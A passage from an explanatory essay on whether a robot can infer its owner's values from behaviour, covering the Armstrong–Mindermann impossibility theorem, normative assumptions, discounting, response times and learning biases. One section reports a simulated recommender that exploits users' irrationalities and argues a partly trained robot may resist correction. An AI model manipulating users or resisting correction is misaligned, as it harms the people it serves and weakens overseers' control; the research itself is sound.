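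To make simplicity precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Write K(p, R) for the complexity of a pair and K(π) for that of the policy. Anyone who has a program for a pair that fits the policy can turn it into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. K(π) therefore can't exceed K(p, R) by more than a small amount. And anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into a program for a degenerate pair by adding a few lines, such as "give 1 point for the action this policy would take, and 0 for any other". Putting the two steps together,

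K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits the policy, where c is the length of the added instructions. No explanation of the owner's behaviour, including the true one, can be more than c bits shorter than the degenerate ones. The negated pair takes even less work to build, since it needs only two minus signs.

The argument depends on c being small, and c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stood for the true planner and reward, while every other pair took millions of symbols to write. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages. They list the operations their constructions use, such as applying a planner to a reward,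 reversing two signs, or finding the action with the highest number. A language is c-reasonable if a degenerate or negated pair built from any other pair is at most c more complex than the original. In ordinary programming languages, each of these operations takes a few lines. Someone would have to design a language with the answer in mind to make them difficult, although what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question.

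Another possible remedy is to count running time as well as program length. The greedy planner has to look up the reward of every action, and with the reward for doing what she did, each lookup runs her whole policy again. If she has 1,000 possible actions, this takes about 1,000 times as long as running the policy once. Some measures of complexity add the logarithm of the running time to the program length, which would add about 10 bits to this pair's complexity. Others add the running time itself, which could increase it far more.

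Neither measure removes the problem. The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner can avoid the delay if it receives the program that computes the reward instead of only the reward's values. It then checks whether that program is a wrapper around a policy, and if so, runs the policy once and copies the result. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and it requires the greedy planner to be able to read source code.

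They also consider narrower rules. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, while penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in one group of states and the greedy planner in the rest could still meet the requirement. The negated pair would meet it whenever the true pair did, since its planner and reward are each almost exactly as complex as the true ones.

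The implications for machine learning in practice are less clear, because designers usually express a preference for simplicity through penalties, known as regularisation, and rarely through Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah made this point in a note introducing a post by Armstrong on the same theorem. He wrote that the proof doesn't obviously extend to every such penalty, though he took it to suggest that they would fail too.

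### What remains a conjecture

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs have close to the shortest possible description, and that the negated pair's description is about as long as the original's. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture informally, but do not prove, that the pair people would endorse has a longer description than the degenerate ones. To prove it, they would have to define a reasonable decomposition formally, and they note that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

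The conjecture matters because the usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each additional bit of length. If the endorsed pair were the shortest of all and turning it into a degenerate pair took 20 more bits, the robot would favour the endorsed pair by about a million to one, but if it were 1,000 bits longer than the degenerate pair, the robot would dismiss it. The NeurIPS reviewer who found the first theorem unoriginal also complained that the constant c might be large and that Armstrong and Mindermann had given no upper limit for it. The draft the reviewer read contained a formal theorem on this point, but it rested on an assumption the reviewer considered strong and unjustified. The reviewer found Armstrong and Mindermann's later explanation convincing and raised the score, but the published paper has the conjecture instead of the theorem.

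Their main argument for this is that the endorsed pair contains information about mistakes. In the table, the plausible pair implies that the owner chose correctly about the papers and lost 0.4 points over the newspapers. In the pairs with the indifferent and greedy planners she loses nothing, and in the anti-greedy pair she loses one point every time. A pair that described a real person would have to specify the size of her mistakes in every situation. In a well-known anchoring experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced what they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify by how much.

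This information also doesn't seem to follow from the policy by any simple rule, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambling, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition of the owner's behaviour would therefore partly reflect the culture and history of whoever produced it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their actions without finding one, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not a proof.

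This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the conjecture is about the difference in complexity between the endorsed pair and the owner's policy. The pair may be enormously complex, but the policy is too. If her brain contains something like a set of wants and a flawed procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might work by simulating both. The degenerate pairs, which contain a program for her policy, would then contain the true planner and reward, and would be slightly longer than that pair alone. Christiano's essay gives some reason to doubt that the brain is so neatly divided. He describes human decisions as the product of a mess of interacting processes and isn't sure there is a good answer to what a person without flaws would do.

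Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, go further than the original paper and state as fact that preferences and irrationalities together are strictly more complex than the policy. They write this as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of an observer's uncertainty. The inequality is correct whenever the policy leaves any doubt about the pair, because someone who knows the pair can work out the policy but not the other way round. But this only restates that behaviour doesn't identify the pair. It implies nothing about the length of the shortest program for any particular pair, and the shortest programs for the degenerate pairs are hardly longer than the policy's, so it doesn't prove the conjecture.

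The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It is about as simple as the true pair in any reasonable language, and no general rule determines which of the two is a few bits shorter. Similar redundancies in physics are harmless. If physicists swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" for all electric charges, their theories would make the same predictions and engineers would build the same things. But the sign of the owner's reward affects what the robot does, including whether it throws out her papers with the rubbish.

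### Where the missing assumptions come from

A robot can't tell from behaviour alone whether its owner pursues what she wants or reliably does the opposite, because both kinds of owner could behave identically. It is natural to object that the theorem relies on planners that don't exist, since an animal that worked against its own interests would soon die out. Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute that such planners are implausible, but they argue that the robot has to start with that judgement. They call such judgements normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which the robot can't learn by observing her.

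Some psychologists explain apparent mistakes as the best a brain could do with limited computing power in the environment where it evolved. On this assumption, an observer who knew enough about that environment could in principle work backwards from behaviour to goals. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly aren't. Similarly, Christiano thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it is most likely to be something like reproductive success, which people don't want a household robot to pursue for them.

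Assuming that people are roughly rational works in narrow tasks. Christiano's example is driving, where people's errors are small and a simple model describes them well. He doubts that the same model would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Shah and colleagues responded to the theorem with a weaker assumption, that people are close to noisily rational, and let a machine learn the details.

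A stronger objection is that people regularly infer one another's goals, often correctly, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't derive from watching behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong give three examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that is bad; moral values matter more than tastes; and unconscious prejudices aren't part of what a person really wants. Most people find such statements too obvious to mention, and programmers may build them into a system without noticing, for example when they correct "obvious" errors in its data. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. A machine can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour, but it might learn them if it also has enough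 labels.

An observer who lacked these assumptions could badly misjudge people. In a discussion of the post *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one participant suggested that aliens could learn what people want by watching how they spend energy, since energy is always scarce. Someone replied that these aliens would see people passing up many chances to make a profit and might conclude that people don't want to be rich. The aliens could test this by pointing out a chance and seeing whether anyone took it, but they would need to know what each person had already noticed, forgotten or turned down for something better.

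Armstrong is fairly optimistic. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he describes the inference of values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because different people make similar assumptions about one another. Researchers could try to extract these assumptions from people and give them to the machine instead of deriving them from first principles. A critic in the comments replied that this is no easier than the original problem, since the way a person judges other people is as hard to identify from behaviour as her own preferences are. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but he didn't think it was insoluble.

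### Alice at the poker table

The negated pair seems absurd because it requires an owner who works against herself. But two opposite rewards can also fit the same behaviour when the person is quite sensible in both cases, as shown by Xavier O'Rourke's example, which Armstrong first published in *Poker example* (2018).

Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to choose between calling (matching his bet so that they compare hands) and folding (giving up the money already on the table). In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, she holds a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want to win money, or she may want Bob himself and hope that winning big will put him in a good mood. In this hand, one reward is exactly the negative of the other.

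| | She thinks Bob has the weaker hand | She thinks Bob has the stronger hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants money | She calls | She folds |
| She wants Bob to win | She folds | She calls |

When Alice calls, she may have worked out the odds from the cards and be playing to win, or have judged Bob by his confidence and be playing to lose. Her choice rules out two of the four combinations of belief and goal, but leaves both beliefs and both goals possible.

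Armstrong argues that seeing more of the evening may not settle what Alice wants, even if an observer sees how she reacts to Bob's flirting or what she does if she catches sight of his cards. If she wants Bob, she may have played hard for money earlier so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not help much either, since people have strong reasons to mislead others about both poker strategy and attraction. Armstrong accepts that further observation would probably settle the matter for a real woman, but *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that this is only because observers already assume a great deal about how people behave. One can describe an agent that wants Bob and yet acts in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. Such an agent wouldn't be recognisably human, but only someone who already had a model of humans could rule it out.

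The example also suggests a way around the theorem, which assumes that the observer knows only the policy. Suppose the observer could read the program Alice runs. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but the first looks like the program of someone who wants money, and the second like that of someone who wants to lose. Two people with the same policy could differ in the same way, so a person's brain may contain evidence about her goals that her policy doesn't.

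To use this evidence, the observer has to know what the parts of the program mean. The variables in Armstrong and Mindermann's two programs have names such as "P_win", but neurons don't come with labels. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans might partly fill this gap by showing how the brain handles particular concepts and images. Armstrong proposes to look for the mental models in which people mark some outcomes as better than others, and to treat these marks as the raw material of their preferences. This would get around the theorem, but he says it relies on the normative assumption that the marks correspond to what a person really wants. The critic in the discussion objected that when Alice thinks about what Bob wants, her brain also represents some outcomes as good, even though those preferences aren't hers. The critic also expected that most neuroscientists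 would doubt whether anyone could do this within ten years. Armstrong conceded that his appeal to neuroscience was mostly science fiction for the moment.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's program may not be enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017) describes a very simple agent with two buttons. It keeps pressing the first, but whenever an outsider presses a third button, X, it switches to the other one. One can say that it wants to press the first button and X is a kind of coercive brain surgery, that it wants to press the second and X frees it from social obligations, or that X changes which of the two it enjoys. Further inspection could not decide between these descriptions, because the agent's program contains nothing else. A human brain is far richer and may well contain structure that favours one description, but someone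 still has to judge which structures count as wanting.

### The danger of learning her mistakes first

If a robot knew its owner's planner, it could work out most of her reward from her policy. A designer might therefore want to teach the robot about human biases before it infers values. Gorman and Armstrong argue against this order, because a robot that knows people's weaknesses but not yet their values is well placed to exploit them.

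They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day from 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to a user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The closer a video is to the user on all ten, the more likely she is to finish it, but she benefits only from a close match with her preferences. The system's only goal is to have her finish the video. The simulation averages the results for 150 users and assigns zero value to whatever else they might have done with their time.

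A system with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off by about 2.4 points per video. A system that chose the videos users would like best got them to finish only about 46 per cent, but left them better off by about 3 points per video. A system given only the users' preferences was at first as good at getting videos watched as one given only their irrationalities, but the second did users more harm. As each learned the information it lacked, its results moved towards those of the system with complete information.

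Much of this follows from Gorman and Armstrong's simulation setup, in which the system never cares about the user. We can therefore infer little from it about a robot that is trying to serve its owner but is unsure how. It is more relevant to the period before such a robot is finished. Gorman and Armstrong expect designers to find the right normative assumptions by trial and error, adding some, watching what the machine does and correcting them. Until they finish, the machine pursues a partly wrong reward and may have a reason to resist the next correction. It will be better at resisting the more it has learned by then about how people decide.

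## What stays ambiguous under narrower models, and which further evidence helps

The impossibility theorem allows any planner, even one that makes a person work against her own wishes, but designers usually allow far fewer. Suppose the robot assumes that its owner is noisily rational and discounts the future, so it has to learn only her reward, her noise level and how she discounts. This assumption rules out the negated pair, but several explanations of her behaviour remain, and some of them imply opposite ways of treating her papers.

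### Strong wishes or careful choices

Noisily rational choices depend only on the ratio of value to noise, so multiplying every reward and the noise level β by the same positive number leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. An owner who values keeping the papers at 1 and has a noise level of 0.5 presses stop 88 per cent of the time, and so does an owner who values keeping them at 10 and has a noise level of 5.

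The equivalence also holds in the models economists use, where a person accounts for the noise in her own later choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give the value of a state in those models as β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β). Multiplying both Q and β by c multiplies this value by c.

In the off-switch game, this ambiguity is harmless. If U becomes cU and β becomes cβ, the owner lets the action proceed exactly as often as before, and every term of the deference incentive grows by the same factor:

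Δ′ = E[π(U)cU] − max(E[cU], 0) = cΔ.

The sign of Δ doesn't depend on c, so a robot that learns the stakes and the noise from the same choices can decide whether to wait without knowing c. But c matters when the decision also involves a number from another source, such as a penalty of 0.05 that the designer attaches to every question. That penalty may outweigh Δ if c is small and hardly matters if c is large.

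The robot can do harm when it takes β from one setting and the stakes from another. Suppose it has watched its owner buy furniture, where she typically misjudges values by £20. It believes that clearing the hallway is worth £10 to her on average, with a standard deviation of £10. She knows her papers well and misjudges them by only £5, so asking her is worth £0.54 by the formula from the earlier worked example. A robot that uses the £20 from the furniture shop calculates −£1.66 and throws out the box without asking. If the robot instead carries a small noise level into a decision where she is much less reliable, it waits for answers that are worse than its own guess, which leaves her somewhat worse off but still in control.

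Researchers often fix the scale by convention. Kang sets the noise to 1, which is convenient within one dataset but makes rewards from two datasets hard to compare. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes some models of drivers' route choices that let the noise differ from one road to the next. Ratios within one setting don't depend on the convention. A driver's choices can show how much she would pay to save an hour, because c multiplies the value of both money and time. In the same way, the robot can learn that its owner would spend twenty minutes searching to save her papers, but not how strongly she feels about either.

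### Impatience, urgency and belief

A person who takes 10 now over 15 next week may discount rewards by more than a third for a week's delay. Or she may be perfectly patient but have a bill to pay today, or doubt that the 15 will arrive.

Economists have studied this ambiguity since the 1980s in models of dynamic discrete choice. They want to know people's rewards in order to predict responses to changes that nobody has tried, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to work backwards from choice frequencies to values:

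β log[P(a | s)/P(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

If β is 1 and the owner presses stop 88 per cent of the time, stopping is worth 2 more to her than letting the robot carry on. Her choices determine only this difference, which combines what she gets now with what she expects later. She may enjoy having the papers around, which is worth 2 to her today. Or she may get nothing from them today but see a 50 per cent chance of needing them next year, when they would be worth 5. If she discounts that year by a factor of 0.8, this also comes to 2. The total is the same if, with that discount, she sees a 25 per cent chance of a need worth 10, or if she is sure to have a need worth 5 but discounts the year by a factor of 0.4.

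Treating her beliefs and discount factor as unknown makes the problem much worse. In the earlier example of 10 states and 4 actions, the policy provided 30 facts for determining 40 rewards. Her beliefs about what each action leads to add 360 unknowns and the discount factor adds one, for a total of 401. Rawat and Rust point out that one solution always fits, in which the reward for each action in a state is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it there (times the noise level β, if that isn't 1). The probabilities in each state add up to one, so every state then has a value of log 1 = 0 and the future makes no difference to her. This solution closely resembles the degenerate pair that rewards her for doing what she did, and it still fits even though the planner is now a standard one.

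Economists narrow the possibilities by restricting some of the unknowns. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's expectations match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. If the owner keeps twenty-year-old papers because she wrongly thinks the tax office can ask for them, a robot that assumes she is right about the tax office will conclude that she values the papers for their own sake. If the reward is known, it can be used to infer beliefs instead. It is reasonable to assume that a professional tennis player wants to win the game, and a 2025 analysis by Anderson and colleagues used this assumption to infer what servers believe about the effect of serving in each direction.

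Beliefs about which options exist also matter. Tran and colleagues note that an analyst of route choice doesn't see which routes a driver considered, and that a flexible reward can mistakenly explain choices that were due to some options being unavailable. Similarly, an owner who let the box go may not have heard the robot ask, and so may not have known there was a choice.

Researchers often just assume a value for the discount factor, but Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that choices can identify it under rational expectations, given certain restrictions on the reward. As a simple example of such a restriction, suppose the owner keeps her papers only for an audit, so they bring her no benefit or trouble before then, and she won't have to decide about them again. She presses stop 88 per cent of the time when the audit is a month away and 73 per cent when it is a year away. The logarithm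 of the odds falls from 2 to 1, so eleven months of delay halve the value of the papers. If she discounts by the same factor γ each month, γ¹¹ = 0.5 and γ is about 0.94. Her noise level and the value of the papers cancel out of the calculation.

The answer depends on both the restriction and the form of discounting. A hyperbolic discounter, who gives a reward t months away the weight 1/(1 + 0.1t), would produce the same two percentages. With an audit two years away, the first owner would press stop 62 per cent of the time and the second 66 per cent. A robot would need hundreds of such decisions to tell them apart.

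### Fixing the reward of one action

Even an observer who knows the discount factor and the beliefs cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. Economists often remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost.

Researchers disagree about how much this assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly, and those rewards may lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. Both points are correct, but the second matters more for a robot that must act in situations where it has never observed its owner.

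Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 analysis of people who read fiction in paid instalments, in which Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who quits a story gets nothing more from it. That seems reasonable. Assigning zero to "the robot is off" is harder to justify, because the robot can still affect its owner after she presses the button. If it stops halfway up the stairs with the box, she has to climb over it, and scoring that state as zero distorts the rewards of everything else the robot could have done there.

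A designer can also choose among the remaining rewards by preferring a simple one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies people whose rewards change over time, which adds a new set of free parameters at every step. Its algorithm finds the explanation with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the last step, using a single reward for as many steps as that reward can explain before it allows another. If the owner guards her papers until she has filed her tax return and lets them go afterwards, the algorithm might find one change of reward. Simplicity is more useful here than it was in the impossibility proof, because the designer has already fixed the planner, but it is still an assumption about the owner that her behaviour doesn't establish.

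For some purposes, this ambiguity doesn't matter. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that observers can correctly predict certain responses to change even when they can't identify the reward. They also describe how Google Maps researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and used it to improve route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Most of those trips presumably resembled trips other drivers had already made. But Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces current journeys may still mispredict how drivers would respond to a new toll or a closed road.

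### People whose patience changes

Exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, is the only kind under which a person never changes her mind merely because time has passed. Experiments suggest that people do change their minds this way, and hyperbolic discounting fits their behaviour better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study how much a person's behaviour reveals about her reward when she does not discount exponentially.

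In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. A person who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining and exercising is better than going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

Her behavior depends on how she handles this conflict. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive one joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that she won't exercise and never joins. All three have the same reward and the same discounting, but an observer who doesn't know which type he is watching could easily conclude that the sophisticated person dislikes gyms.

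Even if the robot knows what kind of person it is observing and exactly how she discounts, her behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. For noisy versions of the naive and the sophisticated person, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the reward up to an adapted form of potential-based shaping. Under exponential discounting, shaping was harmless as long as the robot planned in the same environment with the same discount factor. With these models of the person, it can be harmful if the robot plans more patiently than its owner.

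Suppose the owner gives next week's rewards a weight of 0.5 relative to today's, while the robot gives them a weight of 0.9. The table shows three possible effects of keeping the box rather than letting it go. Once she has kept the box, she has no further choices to make about it.

| Effect now | Effect next week | Total, as she weighs it | Total, as the robot weighs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (clutter) | +10 (she needs the papers) | 1 | 5 |
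| +1 (mild relief) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +6 (great relief) | −10 (the clutter gets in her way) | 1 | −3 |

She behaves identically in all three cases, but the patient robot would keep the box in the first two and throw it out in the third. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps. Whenever the person and the robot weigh the next step differently, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour in her but a different best policy for the robot. The proof doesn't establish how likely a learning algorithm is to settle on such a reward.

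A designer could avoid this result by having the robot use the owner's discounting. The robot would then have to decide whether to serve the woman's earlier wish to join the gym or her current wish to go home. The same problem arises if she asks for a clear hallway in the morning and presses stop in the evening. Choosing between her earlier and later wishes requires a normative assumption.

### Other environments and other people

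A second environment can distinguish the three rows of the table. Suppose a caretaker removes half of all boxes left in the hallway before the week ends, and the owner knows this. Keeping the box now brings next week's effect only half the time, so its total value to her is −1.5 in the first row, 1 in the second and 3.5 in the third. With β = 1, she would press stop 18, 73 and 97 per cent of the time, respectively. This is a simple example of Cao and colleagues' result that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

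The robot has to know her noise level and her discounting to use this evidence fully. If it doesn't know β, it can learn the effects now and next week from the two environments only as multiples of β, so their scale stays ambiguous. If it doesn't know how she discounts, it can learn the effect now and the discounted effect next week, but it can't separate the delayed reward from her patience. Changing the length of the delay, but not the probability of the delayed reward, helps separate the two if the robot knows the form of her discounting, as in the audit example.

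A robot may not need to learn the full reward. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 result by Rolland and colleagues for environments whose transition probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. What a robot learns from behaviour in such environments is guaranteed to carry over to new ones, even if the reward remains partly ambiguous. All these results assume that the person wants the same things and decides in the same way everywhere, and understands how the environments differ. If she hasn't heard about the caretaker, for example, the robot will misread her.

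Other methods use a single environment and restrict the reward instead. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced, trains a network to distinguish expert behaviour from the machine's own, and splits the resulting score into a reward and a potential. In one simulation, where a four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs, a machine that had learned only to imitate failed completely, while one with a reward from adversarial IRL learned to crawl. Kang shows that the split is guaranteed to be correct only under four conditions: the reward depends on the state alone, each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, the environment is suitably connected, and the training reaches its exact optimum. The first condition would prevent the robot from concluding that its owner likes pressing stop for its own sake. It would not hold for an owner who cares how the robot does something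 as well as how things turn out.

Observing a second person can resolve the ambiguity in the same way as observing a second environment. If someone had the same reward as the owner but gave next week a weight of 0.9, keeping the box would be worth 5, 1 or −3 to him in the three rows, and his choices would show which row is correct. Yao and colleagues (2024), also cited by Rawat and Rust, show that watching experts with different planning horizons identifies both the reward and the discount factors. Assuming a shared reward is plausible for experts doing the same job, but much less so for members of a household. The owner's husband may dislike boxes, and a robot that assumed he shared her tastes would mistake his dislike for a difference in patience.

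### How long she takes to decide

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close in value. An observer who times a choice therefore has evidence about the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

Further evidence can help even before anyone chooses a model of the noise. Suppose that on 60 per cent of days, stopping the robot is worth 1 more to its owner than letting it carry on, and on the other 40 per cent it is worth 5 less. She presses stop on most days, although stopping is worth 1.4 less to her on average across all days. The Boltzmann model excludes this case by assuming symmetric noise, but her choices alone can't show whether that assumption is true.

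Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, give a condition under which response times remove the need for such an assumption. It amounts to checking that, at every point on the clock, she has by then pressed stop at least as often as she has said yes. Let v be the value of stopping minus the value of carrying on at the moment she decides, and suppose that a larger gap in either direction always means a faster decision. The decisions she makes within a given time are then those in which the gap exceeds some threshold θ. If the condition holds, v is above θ at least as often as it is below −θ, for every θ. Since

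E[v] = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > θ) − P(v < −θ)] dθ,

the average of v can't be negative, and stopping is at least as good for her on the whole.

In the example, her presses are slow and her rarer go-aheads are fast, so the condition fails and the observer draws no conclusion. If stopping were worth 5 more on most days and 1 less on the others, her presses would be fast and her go-aheads slow, and the condition would hold. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that if the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the observer has never seen her compare. They prove that the standard models of noisy choice in economics and psychology always produce data that meet their condition.

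One of those models, drift-diffusion, also makes it possible to separate the reward from the noise. In the version used by Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, evidence builds up in the person's mind at an average rate r, the difference in reward between the two options, with random fluctuations of a fixed size. She decides when the total reaches a or −a, so a larger a means a more cautious person. The model implies

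P(stop) = 1/(1 + exp(−2ar)), average time = a tanh(ar)/r.

The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/(2a), so choices alone give only the product ar. If each press counts as 1 and each go-ahead as −1, her average choice is tanh(ar), and dividing this by her average time gives r/a. The product and the ratio together determine r and a. For example, an owner with r = 1 and a = 1 presses stop 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. An owner with r = 0.5 and a = 2 presses it equally often but takes 3.05 seconds.

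Scale and noise are still partly equivalent, because separating them depends on treating the size of the fluctuations as fixed. If the fluctuations, r and a are all twice as large in one person as in another, the two people make the same choices in the same times. An observer must therefore assume equal internal noise to compare the strength of preferences between people, or between one person's calm and distracted moments.

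Response times help most when preferences are so strong that people almost always choose the same option. With a = 1, a person with r = 3 picks the better option 99.8 per cent of the time and one with r = 4 does so 99.97 per cent of the time, so hundreds of choices might not distinguish them. Their average response times, 0.33 and 0.25 seconds, differ by a quarter. For rewards that are linear in the features of the options, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, and that using response times reduces this to polynomial growth. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) had also found that response times add the most when preferences are strong, but its method relied on an algorithm that chose which questions to ask. Sawarni and colleagues drop that requirement and report better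 results than with choices alone on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including comparisons of images. Such tests are better evidence of how well the method works when people follow the model than of whether people follow it.

Response times also reflect things other than hesitation. If the owner with r = 1 and a = 1 needs an extra second to see which box the robot is holding, a robot that mistakes this second for deliberation will estimate r at 0.66. Sawarni and colleagues designed their method so that small errors about this extra time have little effect, but they note that it can vary with the material when people have to read. Habit is a more serious problem, because response times would make a robot that already misunderstands the owner more confident in its mistake. If she always presses stop without thinking, she does so very quickly, and under the model that speed implies a strong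 wish to keep everything.

### Asking her

The robot could ask its owner what she wants. Its questions can cover situations she will never face, some of which can distinguish between explanations that her ordinary choices can't. Someone who takes 10 now over 15 next week could say whether she would also take 10 in 52 weeks over 15 in 53. If she would, a steady discount of more than a third per week explains both preferences. If she would rather wait for the 15, either she discounts hyperbolically or she has some special use for the money today, and the robot can ask about that too.

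She can also tell the robot some of what the other methods have to assume, such as whether she knew about the caretaker, what she expects the tax office to demand, or how bad it would be to find a box on the stairs. Scale is harder for her to convey. If she rates her attachment to the papers as 8 out of 10, the robot doesn't know how large her points are, or whether they are the same size as her husband's. A comparison with something else she values, such as money or an hour of her time, is easier to interpret, but it still gives only a ratio. Sawarni and colleagues add that ratings and confidence scores take more effort to give than simple choices.

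All of this evidence depends on her knowing what she wants, understanding the question and answering honestly. She loses nothing by answering a hypothetical question wrongly, and a woman who intends to use the gym may sincerely say that she will and then not go. Her answers are part of her policy, just as pressing a button is, so the impossibility theorem applies to them too. To use her answers, the robot needs a model of how her words relate to her reward, and it can test that model only on questions where it can find out what she wants in some other way.

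## Attempts to learn human biases from data

A robot could make better use of its owner's choices and answers if it learned how she makes decisions instead of assuming it. Several research groups have tried to build methods for learning this. Some infer a person's biases together with her reward, and others study people in tasks where the goal is already known. Different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour, so each group also has to assume something about people.

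### Biases with a known form

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. As with the owner's habit of pressing stop, a noisily rational model may predict her behaviour well and still get her values wrong. Evans et al. instead specify the biases a person might have and infer the strength of each one along with her reward.

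Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting. In the notation used so far, the person chooses according to

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(EU(s, a, d)/β),

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

Here d is how many steps ahead she is imagining, which is zero when she acts. EU(s, a, d) is the value she places on taking action a in state s when it is d steps ahead, and k is how steeply she discounts. The expectation E covers what may happen next and the action a′ she thinks she will take next. As in the gym example, a naive person expects to choose a′ using today's weights, while a sophisticated one foresees the temptation. If she is unsure about the world, such as whether a restaurant is open, the expectation also covers her beliefs.

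The observer starts with a probability for every combination of reward, beliefs, noise, discounting and type of person. Evans and colleagues treat all values within fixed limits as equally likely. The observer then watches what the person does and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

In the paper's main example, a woman walks through a small town to get lunch. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but turns off just before it and eats at a doughnut shop. Another branch of the same shop is closer to where she started. She should have gone to that branch if she had wanted doughnuts all along, or kept walking if she wanted the café.

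An example with invented numbers illustrates what an observer can learn from this walk. Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 5 to her and the café is worth 9. The nearer doughnut shop is five steps from her starting point, in another direction. The second is six steps away and the café is eight. At the start, the café's discounted value is 9/9 = 1 and that of the nearer doughnuts is 5/6 ≈ 0.83, so she sets off for the café. Five steps later, the second doughnut shop is one step away and the café is three. The doughnuts' discounted value is now 5/2 = 2.5 and the café's is 9/4 = 2.25, so she gives in.

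With the same discounting, she would take this route for any café reward between 7.5 and 10. If the café were worth less than 7.5, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more than 10, she would have resisted the second shop. The observer can conclude that she likes the café between 1.5 and 2 times as much as doughnuts, even though she ate doughnuts. Without discounting, the observer could explain the walk only by noise or a false belief, such as her not knowing that the nearer shop was open.

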